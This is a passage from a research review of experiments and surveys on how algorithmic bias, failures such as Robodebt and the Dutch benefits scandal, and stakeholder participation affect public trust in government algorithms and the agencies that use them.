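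Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, found the opposite in an experiment with 179 Americans. Participants saw assessments of how likely ten loan applicants were to repay, then learned whether each had repaid. Some read that a credit analyst had made the assessments, and others that a statistical model had. The assessments attributed to the analyst and the model were identical and included four mistakes, all about applicants who repaid. The mistakes concerned two men and two women in the unbiased version and four women in the biased version.

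Participants thought the model less fair, less accurate and harder to understand than the analyst, and bias widened the gap. They rated a biased analyst about the same as an unbiased model, so the label alone lowered ratings roughly as much as discrimination against women did. This comparison is imprecise because there were about 45 people for each combination of label and bias. The results may differ from the German survey's because participants saw the model make mistakes and began to rate it lower as soon as they saw the first one, while the students had not seen their system make any.

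The psychologist Yochanan Bigman and colleagues found that people feel less moral outrage when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does. They could still think the algorithm's decisions less fair, because fairness ratings concern the decision, whereas people feel outrage at someone who could have meant to discriminate, and few people think software can. If so, a biased program may escape protest longer than a biased official would, even if people think its decisions just as unfair.

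People who expect officials to be prejudiced may have a particular reason to prefer software. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Bigman's group in which the threat of racial inequality increased people's preference for algorithmic decisions, particularly among minorities. Utz cites similar research on women who fear being judged by prejudiced people, and adds that they are often wrong to believe the algorithm is objective.

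Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) produced this effect by accident in *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice*. They told 716 Americans about a hiring algorithm that gave Black applicants lower scores than White applicants with similar qualifications. Half of the participants first read two paragraphs about how employers had long discriminated against Black applicants and still did, to test whether this history would make the algorithm look worse.

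Reading the history made no difference on average. Participants already thought the algorithm unfair, and their average trust was −1.40 on a scale from −3 to 3. But the effect differed by race. After reading the history, White participants rated the algorithm's scores about 0.3 points less fair and trusted it about 0.3 points less. Participants of other races rated the scores 0.4 points fairer, and their trust rose by 0.2 points, though that rise could be chance.

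The researchers suggest that being reminded of prejudiced employers made the algorithm look more objective by comparison, even though it was discriminating against Black applicants. Black people made up only 37% of the group whose ratings rose, but the main results held when the researchers divided participants into finer racial groups. Some participants read that the algorithm had learned from past human decisions and could repeat their biases. They understood this, but it barely changed their opinion of the algorithm.

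An agency could exploit this reaction by reminding people how biased its caseworkers used to be, which might make its software look fairer without making it any fairer. Amsterdam had evidence that its caseworkers were biased, and it would have been reasonable to publish it. But people also need the software's error rates to judge whether it is an improvement.

### What the researchers mean by trust

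These studies measure trust in different ways, and some do not measure it at all.

| Study | What participants rated |
|---|---|
| Schiff and colleagues | Trust in the algorithm's decisions, from −10 to 10 |
| Lima and colleagues, on hiring and bail | Trust in the algorithm, from 0 (none) to 6 (extreme) |
| Kim and colleagues | Trust that the system makes a good-quality decision, from 1 to 7 |
| Lima and colleagues, on past injustice | Whether they would rely on the algorithm and trust it to produce good scores, from −3 to 3 |
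| Esch and colleagues | Two statements about trust in the particular AI, from 1 to 5 |
| Mok and colleagues | Whether they would trust the analyst or model to decide on real loans, from 1 to 5 |
| Wang and colleagues | Fairness only |
| Utz | Discrimination, and whether it is acceptable for the algorithm to decide |
| Marcinkowski and colleagues | Fairness, willingness to protest or withdraw, and the university's reputation |

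Several of the trust questions are about quality. A hiring algorithm that marks down well-qualified Black applicants is inaccurate, so a participant could stop trusting it for that reason even if she did not care about discrimination. To separate the effect of unfairness from that of inaccuracy, researchers have to compare a biased and an unbiased system that make the same number of mistakes. The loan experiment with the credit analyst did this, but it was the smallest of the experiments.

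Perceived fairness and trust are also so closely correlated that they are hard to tell apart. In the study of past injustice, trust had a correlation of 0.83 with the perceived fairness of both the scores and the procedure, and 0.69 with ratings of how respectfully the algorithm treated applicants. Participants answered all these questions about one algorithm within a few minutes, so some were probably expressing a single opinion several times.

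The experiments show that telling people about a bias lowers both perceived fairness and trust. They do not show that lower perceived fairness causes lower trust, because the researchers could randomise only what people read, not how fair they thought the algorithm was. Esch and colleagues assumed that people judge fairness first and trust follows, but their data would look much the same if a good result raised both separately. The assumption is plausible, since it is hard to imagine trusting a judge you think is unfair, though someone could also distrust a system first and then look for unfairness in it.

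Trust may still matter, separately from perceived fairness, for what people want done. In the study of past injustice, participants who trusted the algorithm less were more likely to want the company to stop using it. Perceived fairness did not help predict this after the researchers accounted for trust. However, participants who rated the algorithm as less fair were more likely to want the company to change it. The researchers warn that the answers are too closely related to say which matters most.

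Almost all the participants were also judging systems that could not affect them. A claimant who has lost her rent money to a wrong decision may react much more strongly than someone paid a dollar or two to read about it. She may also have to keep using the system, whatever she thinks of it. The workers on Mechanical Turk came closest to her position, because the researchers led them to believe that an algorithm had judged their own record and that better-paid work depended on the result. Unlike the other participants, however, they were not asked about trust.

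## Does distrust of an algorithm spread to the institution that uses it?

In most of the experiments on bias, participants said how much they trusted the algorithm. An agency has more to lose if people who hear about faulty software stop trusting the agency itself, or the government as a whole. Experiments suggest that this happens to some extent, but surveys taken after real scandals are much harder to interpret.

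### From one algorithm to the next

In *Algorithmic Transference* (2023), Longoni, Cian and Kyung ran 13 studies with 3,724 people and registered their predictions beforehand. In the first, 205 Americans read a news article about the cut to Tammy Dobbs's home care in Arkansas. Half read that an algorithm had made the cut, and the other half read the same article with "a person" instead. The first group then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely Kentucky's algorithm was to get disability benefits wrong. The second group rated how likely a person working for Kentucky was to do so.

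Those who had read about an algorithm gave an average of 5.32, and those who had read about a person gave 4.84. The researchers found nearly the same gap in a nationally representative sample of 300 Americans who read about errors in Britain's Universal Credit, and again among 202 people from computing and technology who read about Michigan's false fraud accusations. The gap in each study was about half a point, or a third of a standard deviation, which is modest. The researchers call this effect algorithmic transference.

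None of these studies included a group that read about no failure, so the gap might only show that people expect more mistakes from software than from officials, whatever they have just read. To guard against this, the researchers told all 502 participants in another study that 35% to 40% of unemployment benefit calculations are wrong on average. Participants then read that either Michigan's algorithm or a person working for Michigan had got most calculations wrong, and they predicted what would happen in Arkansas. The gap was slightly larger, at 5.44 against 4.77.

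### Why people generalise

Longoni and colleagues think the cause is that people see algorithms as all alike. Psychologists have long known that people notice differences within their own group but see outsiders as much the same. People can therefore see a clerk who makes mistakes as one of many, some of them careful. In the Michigan and Arkansas study, participants rated algorithms as more similar to one another (5.60 on a seven-point scale) than they rated officials (4.46). This difference statistically accounted for about 0.48 of the 0.67 points between the two groups. That is only a correlation, because the researchers did not randomly assign participants to see algorithms as alike.

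In the next study, with 403 people, the researchers tried to change the belief. Some participants also read that states hire different contractors, so their algorithms have very little in common. Without this information, people expected the next algorithm to fail more than the next official by 0.89 points. With it, the gap shrank to 0.19 points, a difference small enough to be chance. If participants had simply disliked software, they would still have expected the algorithm to do worse, so the result supports the researchers' explanation.

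Participants who scored well on a 16-question test about AI and algorithms generalised from the failure as much as those who scored badly. People who felt uneasy about new technology generalised more than those who were comfortable with it.

The researchers suspect that this generalising is unwarranted, since agencies build or buy their systems separately. That is a fair point about software in general, but separate systems can share a mistake. Michigan's system and Robodebt both averaged people's income, so an Australian who had read about Michigan would have been right to worry about Robodebt. An agency can fairly ask people not to judge its software by another agency's failure if it explains how its own software avoids that failure. Saying only that it uses a different contractor might reassure people just as well, even if its software has the same fault.

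### From the software to the agency

In one of the studies, 200 participants read that either an algorithm or a person had failed in monitoring child abuse for the police department of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. They then rated how much they would trust Rhode Island's police department if it used an algorithm, or a person, for this work. Average trust was 2.52 out of 7 for the department with an algorithm and 4.02 for the one with a person, a large difference of more than one standard deviation.

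The 1.5-point difference probably overstates how far distrust spreads. Many people would be reluctant to let software watch for child abuse even if they had never heard of a failure, and this study also had no comparison group that had not heard of one. Expecting more errors accounted for only 0.36 of the 1.5 points, so most of the difference must have other causes. Participants rated only a department that used its own algorithm, so the study does not show that a failed algorithm damages trust in agencies that do not use algorithms.

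The agency responsible for the failure may lose less trust than one might expect. Longoni and colleagues describe earlier research on companies in which people judged a brand less harshly when an algorithm, rather than a person, had caused harm, because they held the algorithm less responsible. If the same is true of government, a careless agency could escape some of the blame for its software, while a careful agency elsewhere could come under suspicion just for using software.

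A careful agency may be able to limit distrust of its algorithm by having an official make the final decision. In a study of 304 people, those who read about a failed algorithm rated the next algorithm's chance of error at 5.39, but only at 4.30 if it would assist a person who made the final decision, about the same as for a person working alone. Participants could not know whether this person would ever correct the software.

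### Faster service and less control

Software that works well can also change how people see the government. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested this with 1,201 people in the United Kingdom, chosen to resemble the population in sex, age and political affiliation. Participants imagined how their country might handle tax returns, welfare claims and bail decisions. For each task, they read one of five randomly chosen descriptions. In the first, officials did the work, slowly and with occasional mistakes. In the second, an AI did it faster and more consistently. The other three repeated the AI's benefits and added a drawback.

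The researchers took the drawbacks from principal-agent theory, which economists and political scientists use to study what happens when someone delegates a task to an agent they cannot fully supervise. An AI may be hard to understand and its decisions hard to challenge, and a government that has dismissed its experienced staff may be unable to manage without it. The researchers call the danger "failure by success" because the better an AI performs at first, the more a government will rely on it and the harder it will be to take back control.

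After each description, participants rated how much they could trust the government to act in citizens' best interests and to make quick and good decisions. The table shows their average trust on a scale from 1 to 7.

| What participants read | Tax | Welfare | Bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials do the work | 3.31 | 2.97 | 3.26 |
| An AI brings benefits | 3.72 | 3.64 | 3.64 |
| The same, but the state now depends on the AI | 2.76 | 2.73 | 2.69 |
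| The same, but people can hardly challenge its decisions | 2.74 | 2.77 | 2.85 |
| The same, but nobody can see how it decides | 2.66 | 2.57 | 2.75 |

Across the three tasks, reading about the benefits raised trust in the government by half a point. When people also read about any of the drawbacks, their trust was about half a point lower than when officials did the tasks.

Welfare is a partial exception. When officials made the decisions, trust was lower than for the other tasks, perhaps because the description mentioned claimants waiting four to six weeks for their money. Compared with officials, only the AI that nobody could understand lowered trust by a statistically significant amount. People who read about a fast AI system that was hard to challenge trusted the government about as much as those who read about slow officials, but almost one point less than those who read only about the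 system's advantages.

Participants also rated whether people were losing control over important government decisions. The average rating rose from 4.14 with officials to 4.50 with a beneficial AI, and to about 5.4 when participants also read about a drawback. A description of the AI's benefits could therefore raise trust in the government while making people feel that they had less control over it. About two thirds or more of those who read about a drawback wanted the government to use less AI.

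The gain in trust may have little to do with AI. The descriptions of officials emphasized delays, and one of the two trust questions was about quick decisions, so hiring more officials might have raised the ratings too. The drawbacks were described in strong language, with one description of the tax office ending in "a dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". Participants answered right after reading, and nobody followed up to see how long the effect lasted.

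The experiment also did not observe anyone's trust rise and then fall. The idea that early success leads to later distrust is a prediction based on comparing responses to different descriptions. The prediction is reasonable because people usually hear about a new system's speed from the agency at its launch and learn about its drawbacks later. The experiment does improve on the earlier British study of welfare claimants, in which dislike of a program and expected loss of trust were correlated, but either could have caused the other. In the experiment, reading about the drawbacks lowered people's trust in the government.

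### When distrust starts with the institution

Distrust can also spread from an institution to the algorithm it uses. In late 2021, Schiff, Schiff and colleagues, in *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, asked 4,198 Americans about a police force that was considering a new AI tool. Some read about their local sheriff's office and others about the FBI. The tool either predicted where crimes would occur or searched for misconduct by officers. Every description mentioned that some researchers and non-profit organisations worried about errors and privacy.

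People trusted the sheriff more than the FBI to use the tool responsibly, by 0.27 points on a five-point scale. They were also slightly more willing to pay taxes for the sheriff's tool and to let it use their personal data. The software's purpose and known faults were the same for both agencies, so the difference came from who used it. On average, people did not care whether the tool targeted the public or police officers.

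Party politics explains much of the difference. Republicans trusted the sheriff's use of AI 0.64 points more than the FBI's, while strong Democrats trusted the sheriff's slightly less. Most American sheriffs are Republicans, so many participants were probably expressing an opinion of the sheriff or the FBI. Similarly, many families in the American child welfare workshops already distrusted the agencies. A survey that finds distrust of both an agency and its software cannot show which came first.

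Some participants read that the force lacked the money and expertise to use the tool fully, but they trusted the force as much as the others did, even though a force that cannot run its software properly deserves less trust, whether or not people like the software.

The policing experiment had no group that read about a police force without AI, so it cannot show whether using AI damages trust in the police. Schiff and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment that comes closer to testing this. Merely mentioning that officers used number-plate readers lowered trust in the police among people who already trusted them a great deal. These people had more trust to lose, so the effect could be smaller among people who are already suspicious.

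### Australia after Robodebt

Australia should be a good place to check whether faulty software does lasting damage to trust in government. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Trust in Australian public services* (2024), based on a survey of over 11,000 people, found that Centrelink and the National Disability Insurance Scheme were the least trusted federal services. Centrelink had also come last the year before, although 63% of respondents trusted it, according to YourLifeChoices' *Public service departments you trust the most*.

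Robodebt may not be the main explanation, because the disability scheme had no part in it and ranked just as badly. Both services decide whether people get money they urgently need, and both refuse some of them. In the following year's survey, satisfaction was 55% for the programme that collects child support from separated parents and 65% for Centrelink. The most popular services included the foreign ministry, which most people deal with only to get a passport.

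The share of people who trusted public services then rose four points in a year, to 62%, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Trust in Australian public services* (2025). Centrelink was one of five agencies for which trust, satisfaction or both rose by more than five points. People whose trust had risen mostly mentioned shorter waits, better websites, clearer communication and helpful staff. A 51-year-old woman recalled that a year before, each person she spoke to at Centrelink had told her something different. Now she could find information online and book a phone call.

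This shows that trust can recover while people still remember a scandal, but it doesn't show that Robodebt did no damage. Australian Public Service Commission (2025) measures trust by whether people agree that "I can trust Australian public services", which covers everything from passports to medicines. The survey also began in March 2019, almost four years after Robodebt did, so it can't be used to compare trust before and after the scheme began. Trust last reached 62% during the pandemic, and the government settled the first Robodebt class action in 2020, so other events had more influence on the national figure.

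Simple arithmetic also makes the harm hard to see. The 381,000 people who paid Robodebt debts are about 1.9% of Australia's roughly 20 million adults. Suppose that 60% of them trusted public services before the scheme and only 20% afterwards. That would be a disastrous loss of trust among the people affected, but it would lower the national figure by only

0.019 × (60 − 20) ≈ 0.8 percentage points.

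Even with 11,000 respondents one year and 15,000 the next, the figure can easily move by a point through chance. Robodebt could also have lowered trust among people who never received a debt but read about the scheme in the newspapers. That loss might be much larger in total, but the survey mixes it with the effects of other events in those years.

To detect the effect on the trust of Robodebt's targets, researchers would need to ask them directly and compare their answers with those of similar Centrelink clients who had no debt. Even then, the targets' distrust might have little to do with software. The department ignored legal warnings, which would be a good reason to distrust it even if clerks had done the averaging by hand. Advocates in Centrelink's trial reference group were wary, which suggests that the damage lasts, but they are not a sample of claimants.

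International figures don't suggest that Australians are unusually distrustful either. In 2023, 46% of Australians trusted the federal government, against an average of 39% across the 30 countries that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) surveyed. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *New OECD survey shows highest ever levels of trust* (2026) reported that Australia also scored above average on six measures of confidence in the government's use of AI. Governments tend to select good news for press releases, but the result is still surprising given Robodebt. Many Australians may blame ministers and officials for the scandal and not think of a faulty calculation as AI.

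Researchers may be better able to study this question with the algorithm that has set home care funding since November 2025. In the 2025 survey, which ended that June, 60% of people who had applied to increase or change their aged care were satisfied with the service. If the survey keeps recording this figure, researchers will have a measurement from before the algorithm, which they lacked for Robodebt. Other changes to aged care took effect at the same time, so a fall in satisfaction could still have several causes.

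### The Netherlands after the benefits scandal

Van Nispen's committee, which conducted the second Dutch inquiry, wrote of the scandal that "a government that does not see people loses trust" (quoted by DutchNews.nl). Trust in the Dutch government fell from 69% in April 2020 to 29% in September 2021, according to *Een longitudinale studie naar het afgenomen vertrouwen gedurende de coronapandemie* ("A longitudinal study of decreased trust during the corona pandemic"; Snel, Engbersen and colleagues, 2023). Rutte's cabinet resigned over the scandal in the middle of this period.

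The researchers surveyed members of an online panel five times, and 50,473 people took part at least once. They attribute much of the fall in trust to the pandemic. Trust was unusually high in April 2020 because people tend to rally behind their leaders in a crisis, and it fell as they became less afraid of the virus and more dissatisfied with the government's measures. The researchers mention the benefits scandal only as one of several issues that competed for attention as the pandemic went on, along with immigration and the damage from gas extraction in Groningen.

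Two details in the results suggest that the scandal was not the main cause. A straight line fitted the fall in trust well, whereas a sudden shock in January 2021 might have produced a steeper drop between the surveys of November 2020 and April 2021. Trust also fell about as much among people with a migration background as among others, although the scandal hit parents without Dutch citizenship particularly hard. Neither detail is conclusive, because a sudden drop is hard to distinguish from a steady one with only five surveys, and at most 3.5% of respondents had a non-Western migration background.

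The wrongly accused parents are an even smaller share of the population than the people affected in Australia. There were about 26,000 of them, roughly 0.2% of the 14 million or so adults in the Netherlands, so a survey of 22,000 people would include only about 40 if every adult were equally likely to be sampled.

*Stable or variable distrust*, a study of voting behaviour, uses a longer record of 15 rounds of a Dutch panel, which ran from 2008, before the risk model, to 2023, after the cabinet fell. Researchers could use such data to compare parents who received childcare benefit with parents who did not. Both groups lived through the same lockdowns, so the pandemic alone would probably not explain a larger fall in trust among the recipients. But this comparison would measure the effect of the whole scandal, and most parents could not have known that the risk model had picked them.

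### Whether people stop claiming

Losing trust matters most if it changes what people do. As Longoni and colleagues point out, people usually cannot choose whether software handles their benefit claim, but they can choose whether to claim. In three of their studies, participants read that either an algorithm or a person had got most decisions wrong. They then rated how likely they would be to apply in their own state if they needed the service, on a scale from 1 (likely) to 7 (unlikely).

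| Service | After an algorithm's failure | After a person's failure |
|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits (299 people) | 3.15 | 2.63 |
| Cash help for poor families (201 parents and expectant parents) | 3.97 | 2.93 |
| Consumer protection (200 people) | 4.36 | 3.56 |

In all three studies, people were less willing to apply after reading about an algorithm, by between a quarter and just over half of a standard deviation. Their expectation that the next algorithm would fail explained only about a quarter to a third of the difference. The rest may come from a dislike of having software decide, which would put some people off even if no system had ever failed. Most people who read about disability benefits still leaned towards applying.

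These answers are intentions, and participants did not face the consequences of acting on them. Someone who needs the money for rent will probably claim it even if she distrusts the software, while someone entitled to a small sum might well decide that claiming it is not worth the risk of a false debt. Distrust may also affect voting. In the Dutch panel, people with little political trust were more likely to vote for anti-establishment parties or not to vote at all, though that finding concerns trust in politics generally.

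Official statistics would be a better test of whether people claim, but a fall in claims alone would not show that people are staying away. For example, 100,000 people might be entitled to a benefit and 80,000 claim it. After a scandal, unemployment falls, leaving 90,000 people entitled, of whom 70,000 claim. Claims have dropped by 10,000, but 72,000 people would have claimed if the rate had stayed at 80%, so at most 2,000 have been put off. An agency that looks only at its budget might count those 2,000 as a saving. Researchers would still have to find out whether the software was the reason they didn't claim.

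Those people would also disappear from its trust ratings. The Australian survey asks people about services they have used in the past year, so someone who has stopped using Centrelink no longer rates it. If a scandal drove away the clients who trusted the agency least, its average score would go up.

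## Do people trust a system more when affected people helped to design it?

An agency that has lost trust over faulty software might regain some by letting affected people help design the replacement, since people rate a procedure as fairer when they can speak in it (the voice effect). But only a few claimants can sit on a design panel. Thousands of others will at most hear that the agency consulted people like them, so any general gain in trust depends on how they respond to that news.

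### What people gave up for a better algorithm

König, Felfeli and colleagues (2022), in *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement in citizens’ perception*, tested most directly how people respond when affected people help to design a system. They ran two conjoint experiments with more than 3,000 people in Germany, chosen to match the population in gender, age and region. The first concerned software that predicts where burglaries will happen, so that police can patrol there. The second added software that predicts who will develop skin cancer, so that doctors can screen them.

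Each participant made ten choices. Each time, they saw two versions of an algorithm and could pick either one or no algorithm at all. The versions differed in four features, each with three levels.

| Feature | First level | Second level | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakeholders' part in the design | None | They give opinions | They give or refuse consent |
| Who can see how it works | Only the software company | The organisation using it, in general terms | Independent experts, who test it thoroughly |
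| Cases it detects, out of 100 | 5 (or 85) | 10 (or 90) | 15 (or 95) |
| Yearly cost per household | €6 | €12 | €18 |

In the second experiment, some participants saw low detection rates, which are realistic for burglaries, and others saw high ones, which are realistic for skin cancer. The researchers made people choose because most people, if asked directly, say they value everything on such a list.

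From the choices, the researchers estimated how much each feature adds to an algorithm's utility, a score for how attractive people find it. If one algorithm's utility is higher than another's by *d*, the model predicts that the share of people choosing the first, among those who choose one of the two, is

1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)).

People were more likely to choose an algorithm if stakeholders had helped design it or if it was transparent, but detection rates mattered far more. In the first experiment, each extra burglary detected out of 100 added about 0.15 to utility. Letting the police see in general terms how the software worked added about 0.68, as much as 4.5 extra burglaries detected. In the second experiment, people would give up transparency for roughly four extra cases detected when detection rates were low, and for just over six when they were high. Involvement counted for less than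 transparency, so a smaller gain in detection would have made up for leaving stakeholders out.

If involvement were worth as much as catching three extra burglaries, which is a guess within that limit, its utility would be 3 × 0.15 = 0.45. If two algorithms differed only in involvement, 61% of people would then pick the one that stakeholders had helped design. But if the one designed without stakeholders caught ten burglaries out of 100 instead of five, its advantage would be 0.75 − 0.45 = 0.30, and 57% would pick it. In this example, people value involvement, but slightly less than catching five more burglaries out of 100.

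Asking stakeholders for their opinion had about the same effect as asking for their consent, although consent gives them something close to a veto and an opinion is not binding. On transparency, thorough testing by independent experts likewise added no more than a general understanding within the police. People seem to have favored an algorithm for having some involvement and some transparency without looking closely at how much. If the public reacts like this outside a survey, an agency could get the full benefit from a single workshop, and the "participation-washing" that critics describe would be a sensible strategy for an agency that cares only about its image.

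König and colleagues argue instead that the law has to guarantee accountability. They reason that if voters mostly want results, officials can justify an opaque algorithm by pointing to public demand, and voters will not do much to stop them.

### The false alarms nobody saw

Participants learned what share of burglaries or cancers the software detected, but not how often it raised a false alarm. The researchers left this out to keep the choices simple. The omission is important because software that predicted a burglary on every street would detect every burglary but also raise many false alarms.

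In the earlier example of 10,000 welfare claimants, the fraud software catches 120 of 200 fraudsters and flags 490 honest people. The agency could catch 140 fraudsters by lowering the score at which the software flags someone. If this raised the share of honest claimants flagged from 5% to 8%, the software would flag 784 of them, or 294 more. A survey like the German one would show only the rise in the detection rate from 60% to 70%. Most people would probably give up involvement for that increase, without learning that they had also accepted 294 more wrongly flagged people.

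The sample matters for the same reason. Anyone can be burgled or get skin cancer, so the German public was a reasonable group to ask about the benefits. With fraud software, taxpayers get most of the benefit and claimants bear the false alarms. König and colleagues expect that people whom an algorithm has harmed, or who have more at stake, might care more about how it is run. They found no consistent differences by age, gender, personality or knowledge of algorithms, but none of these shows who has been subject to an algorithm's decision.

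Claimants' answers to other questions give some indication of how they would choose. Dong and colleagues found that American claimants gave an AI program's errors about 9% less weight than other people did. If claimants also gave detection 9% less weight but valued involvement the same as everyone else, 56% of them would pick the more effective algorithm in the example above, compared with 57% of the public. Claimants would prefer the version with involvement only if they valued involvement about 50% more than the public does. They may value it that much, but nobody has asked them to choose between the two versions.

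Choosing an algorithm is also not the same as trusting it. Someone might pick the software that catches more burglars and still think that the police will misuse it. *Algorithms in the public sector. Why context matters*, by Wenzelburger, König and colleagues, reports another experiment by the same team, in which people's acceptance of an algorithm depended strongly on whether they trusted the organisation using it and how much they personally cared about the problem, and much less on the algorithm's objective performance. In the conjoint experiments, the police force was the same in every version, so trust in the police could not make anyone prefer one version to another. When people judge whether they want a system at all, their opinion of the institution may well outweigh all the features in the table. If so, an agency that claimants already distrust would gain little from announcing that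 it had involved them.

Even the ranking of detection over involvement depends on the other options people are given. In a conjoint experiment with 2,143 people in Britain, on software for visas and parking permits, accuracy and cost also mattered more than human involvement, according to the University of Exeter's *Human input boosts citizens’ acceptance of AI and perceptions of fairness*. Human involvement in that study meant officials taking part in decisions, though, not applicants helping to design the software.

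### Participation in ordinary public decisions

Experiments on public decisions without algorithms have focused more on how people judge the institution. Most find that participation helps. In *Examining attitudes toward public participation across sectors* (Amirkhanyan, Roberts and colleagues, 2024), about 1,000 Americans on Mechanical Turk assessed an invented county programme against hunger. Half read that the organisation running it had an advisory committee, held public meetings and hearings, and kept residents informed. The others read nothing about participation. Each participant also read that a federal auditor had given the programme two, three or four stars out of five.

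People who read about participation rated the programme about a third of a standard deviation higher for efficiency, effectiveness and fairness. One extra star raised the efficiency and effectiveness ratings by about twice as much. Respondents also rated how comfortable they would be, as residents, with how the organisation had planned and run the programme. These averages come from a regression and are on a scale from 1 to 5.

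| Auditor's rating | Nothing about participation | Public participation |
|---|---|---|
| Two stars | 2.45 | 3.37 |
| Three stars | 3.31 | 3.81 |
| Four stars | 4.18 | 4.24 |

Participation made almost no difference for a good programme, but a difference of nearly a full point for a poor one. People were as comfortable with a two-star programme that involved the public as with a three-star one when they had heard nothing about public involvement. The researchers suggest that people may spread the blame when others helped make the decisions, or see participation as a sign of good management.

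This could be a reason for an agency to involve people, or a reason to be suspicious of an agency that advertises their involvement. The programme in the two-star row was just as bad whether or not anyone had attended a hearing. The researchers had also expected people to think participation made the programme less efficient, because meetings take time and money, but people thought it made the programme more efficient. They may have formed a good general impression from a detailed description of a busy organisation and then given higher ratings on every question, none of which was about trust.

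In a small vignette experiment at a South Korean university, about 84 students read about a town that turned unused land into a park. Some read that the officials had consulted residents extensively and changed the plan in response. Some read that the project had succeeded, and others that it was late and over budget. The students then answered 12 questions that measured their trust in the officials' competence, honesty and goodwill. Consultation raised trust, but success raised it more than twice as much.

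When the park was a failure, trust was somewhat higher among students who had read about consultation, but the difference could have been due to chance. The American experiment suggests that participation helps most when a programme does badly. The Korean experiment does not confirm this, but it had about 20 students for each version of the story and could easily have missed such an effect.

A larger South Korean experiment looked at people who opposed a policy that went ahead. *Participatory process, anti-elitism, and legitimacy beliefs in local policy-making* (Kim, Nam and colleagues, 2026) reports a March 2023 survey of 2,083 adults about a budget increase for a public park and the merger of local schools. Participants first said whether they supported each policy. They then read that the local government had decided to go ahead, either after consulting a citizens' forum or without any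 public participation, and rated how legitimate, fair and appropriate the process was.

The forum raised these ratings for both policies, among supporters and opponents. The effect was larger among people who thought politicians talk too much and do too little, or who wanted ordinary people to represent them. If the same is true of software, participation might have the largest effect on people who distrust officials, and so be more useful to a welfare agency than the German results on trust in the organisation suggest. But findings about a school merger may not apply to a fraud check, because a parent whose child's school closes has not been accused of anything.

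The control groups in the American and South Korean studies also differed. The American control group read nothing about participation and could make their own assumptions, while the South Korean control group was told there had been none. Some of the gap in South Korea may therefore come from annoyance at being shut out, and an agency that says nothing about consultation might avoid this effect. Kim, Nam and colleagues measured legitimacy rather than trust because they were interested in how people judged one decision, not in their general confidence in an institution.

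### Being heard and losing anyway

All these participants read about other people's involvement. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) gave some participants a say of their own. The 181 participants, all Americans with work experience, voted on three proposals: a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring, and priority for domestic workers over foreign ones. The researchers set every result to go against the participant's vote.

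About half of the participants had already spent 45 minutes talking to an AI interviewer about their lives and their views on these subjects. Independently of this, about half saw a map of the other participants before learning the result. The map showed where each person probably stood on the proposal, and participants could click on a person to read about their life and hear recordings of them explaining their experiences. They had to explore three profiles, chosen to cover low, medium and high support.

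The interview made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations, but did not significantly raise their trust in the process. The map raised trust by 0.71 standard deviations (90% confidence interval 0.41 to 1.01) among people who had not been interviewed. Among those who had, the gain was 0.53 smaller, or about 0.18. The researchers suggest that people who had been interviewed felt more invested and took defeat harder. One of them said in a follow-up conversation that if a vote failed, "I wouldn't feel that I was heard".

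This is some evidence, though not strong evidence, against the idea that people trust a process more because they had a say in it. Each of the four groups had only 42 to 48 people, and the researchers separately recruited the people who had no interview, so the groups may have differed in ways the statistical controls did not account for. Everybody also had a vote, so the comparison is between a vote with an interview and a vote alone, whereas a claimant normally has neither.

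The map combined several things, including a breakdown of support, the reasons behind it and other people's voices, so we can't tell from the experiment which of them reassured people. The experiment does show that trust can rise without being deserved. The researchers had fixed every result in advance and chosen the profiles on the map to match. Some people who saw only the result correctly suspected that the vote was rigged, while those who also saw the map trusted the vote more.

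### When people really take part

Studies in which people only read about involvement cannot show whether involvement produces a better system, which might earn trust by working well. Testing this requires comparing things that people helped design with things they did not. *Citizen acceptance of co-designed public sector innovation* (2025) comes closest to this comparison. It analysed 603 citizen ratings of 12 prototypes for new public services. Professionals developed some of the prototypes alone. For others, future users helped define the problem and professionals worked out the solution. In a third group, users also helped with the solution.

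Citizens rated the prototypes as better, more useful and easier to use when users had helped define the problem. Prototypes that users had helped with throughout development showed no such advantage. This fits the argument that affected people know what is wrong but may not know how to build a solution. It also supports asking them early, while the problem is still being defined, which Amsterdam did not do with Smart Check.

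Twelve prototypes is a small sample, though. If the three groups were about equal in size, each had around four prototypes, so one talented team could have changed the result. Usefulness and ease of use are also measures that suit services people want. A claimant investigated by fraud software would be unlikely to judge it on those measures.

Involvement may also help only when the organisation supports it. *Does user involvement in developing public sector innovations* (2024) looked for combinations of conditions that went together with successful innovations. User involvement appeared in these combinations only alongside other strengths, such as backing from senior managers. This is a correlation, and well-managed organisations may both consult more and innovate better. Senior managers strongly backed Robodebt, so the support has to be for acting on what people say.

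Giving people direct control over an algorithm is a stronger kind of involvement and may have a stronger effect. In an experiment by Cheng and Chouldechova, summarised in *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), people became less averse to an algorithm when they could influence how it learned or change its final answer, but not when they could change the information that went into it. However, the participants were using the algorithm to make decisions, like caseworkers who can overrule a score, not claimants who receive one.

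### The experiment that is missing

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that randomly varied whether affected people helped design an automated decision system and then measured how much the people it made decisions about trusted it. There also seems to be no published survey experiment that puts the German question about stakeholder involvement to claimants. Wang and colleagues varied who built an algorithm but did not ask about trust.

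Larger surveys have not filled the gap. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a conjoint experiment on AI regulation with 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. It varied whether rules favoured safety or innovation, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether regulation was national or international. The clearest preference was for safety over innovation, by 12 percentage points. The experiment did not vary whether the people affected had any say.

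Some governments and public bodies involve large numbers of people. Sitra's *Participatory AI development model* describes an online discussion that the Finnish innovation fund held in September 2025 to draw up rules for AI in public services, partly because of concerns about trust. Nearly 6,500 people took part, and citizens wrote 169 of the 194 published statements. But participants were probably more interested in AI than most people, and without a comparable group that did not take part, nobody can tell whether the discussion changed how much they trust public services. Such a comparison also would not measure trust among the millions who never heard of the discussion.

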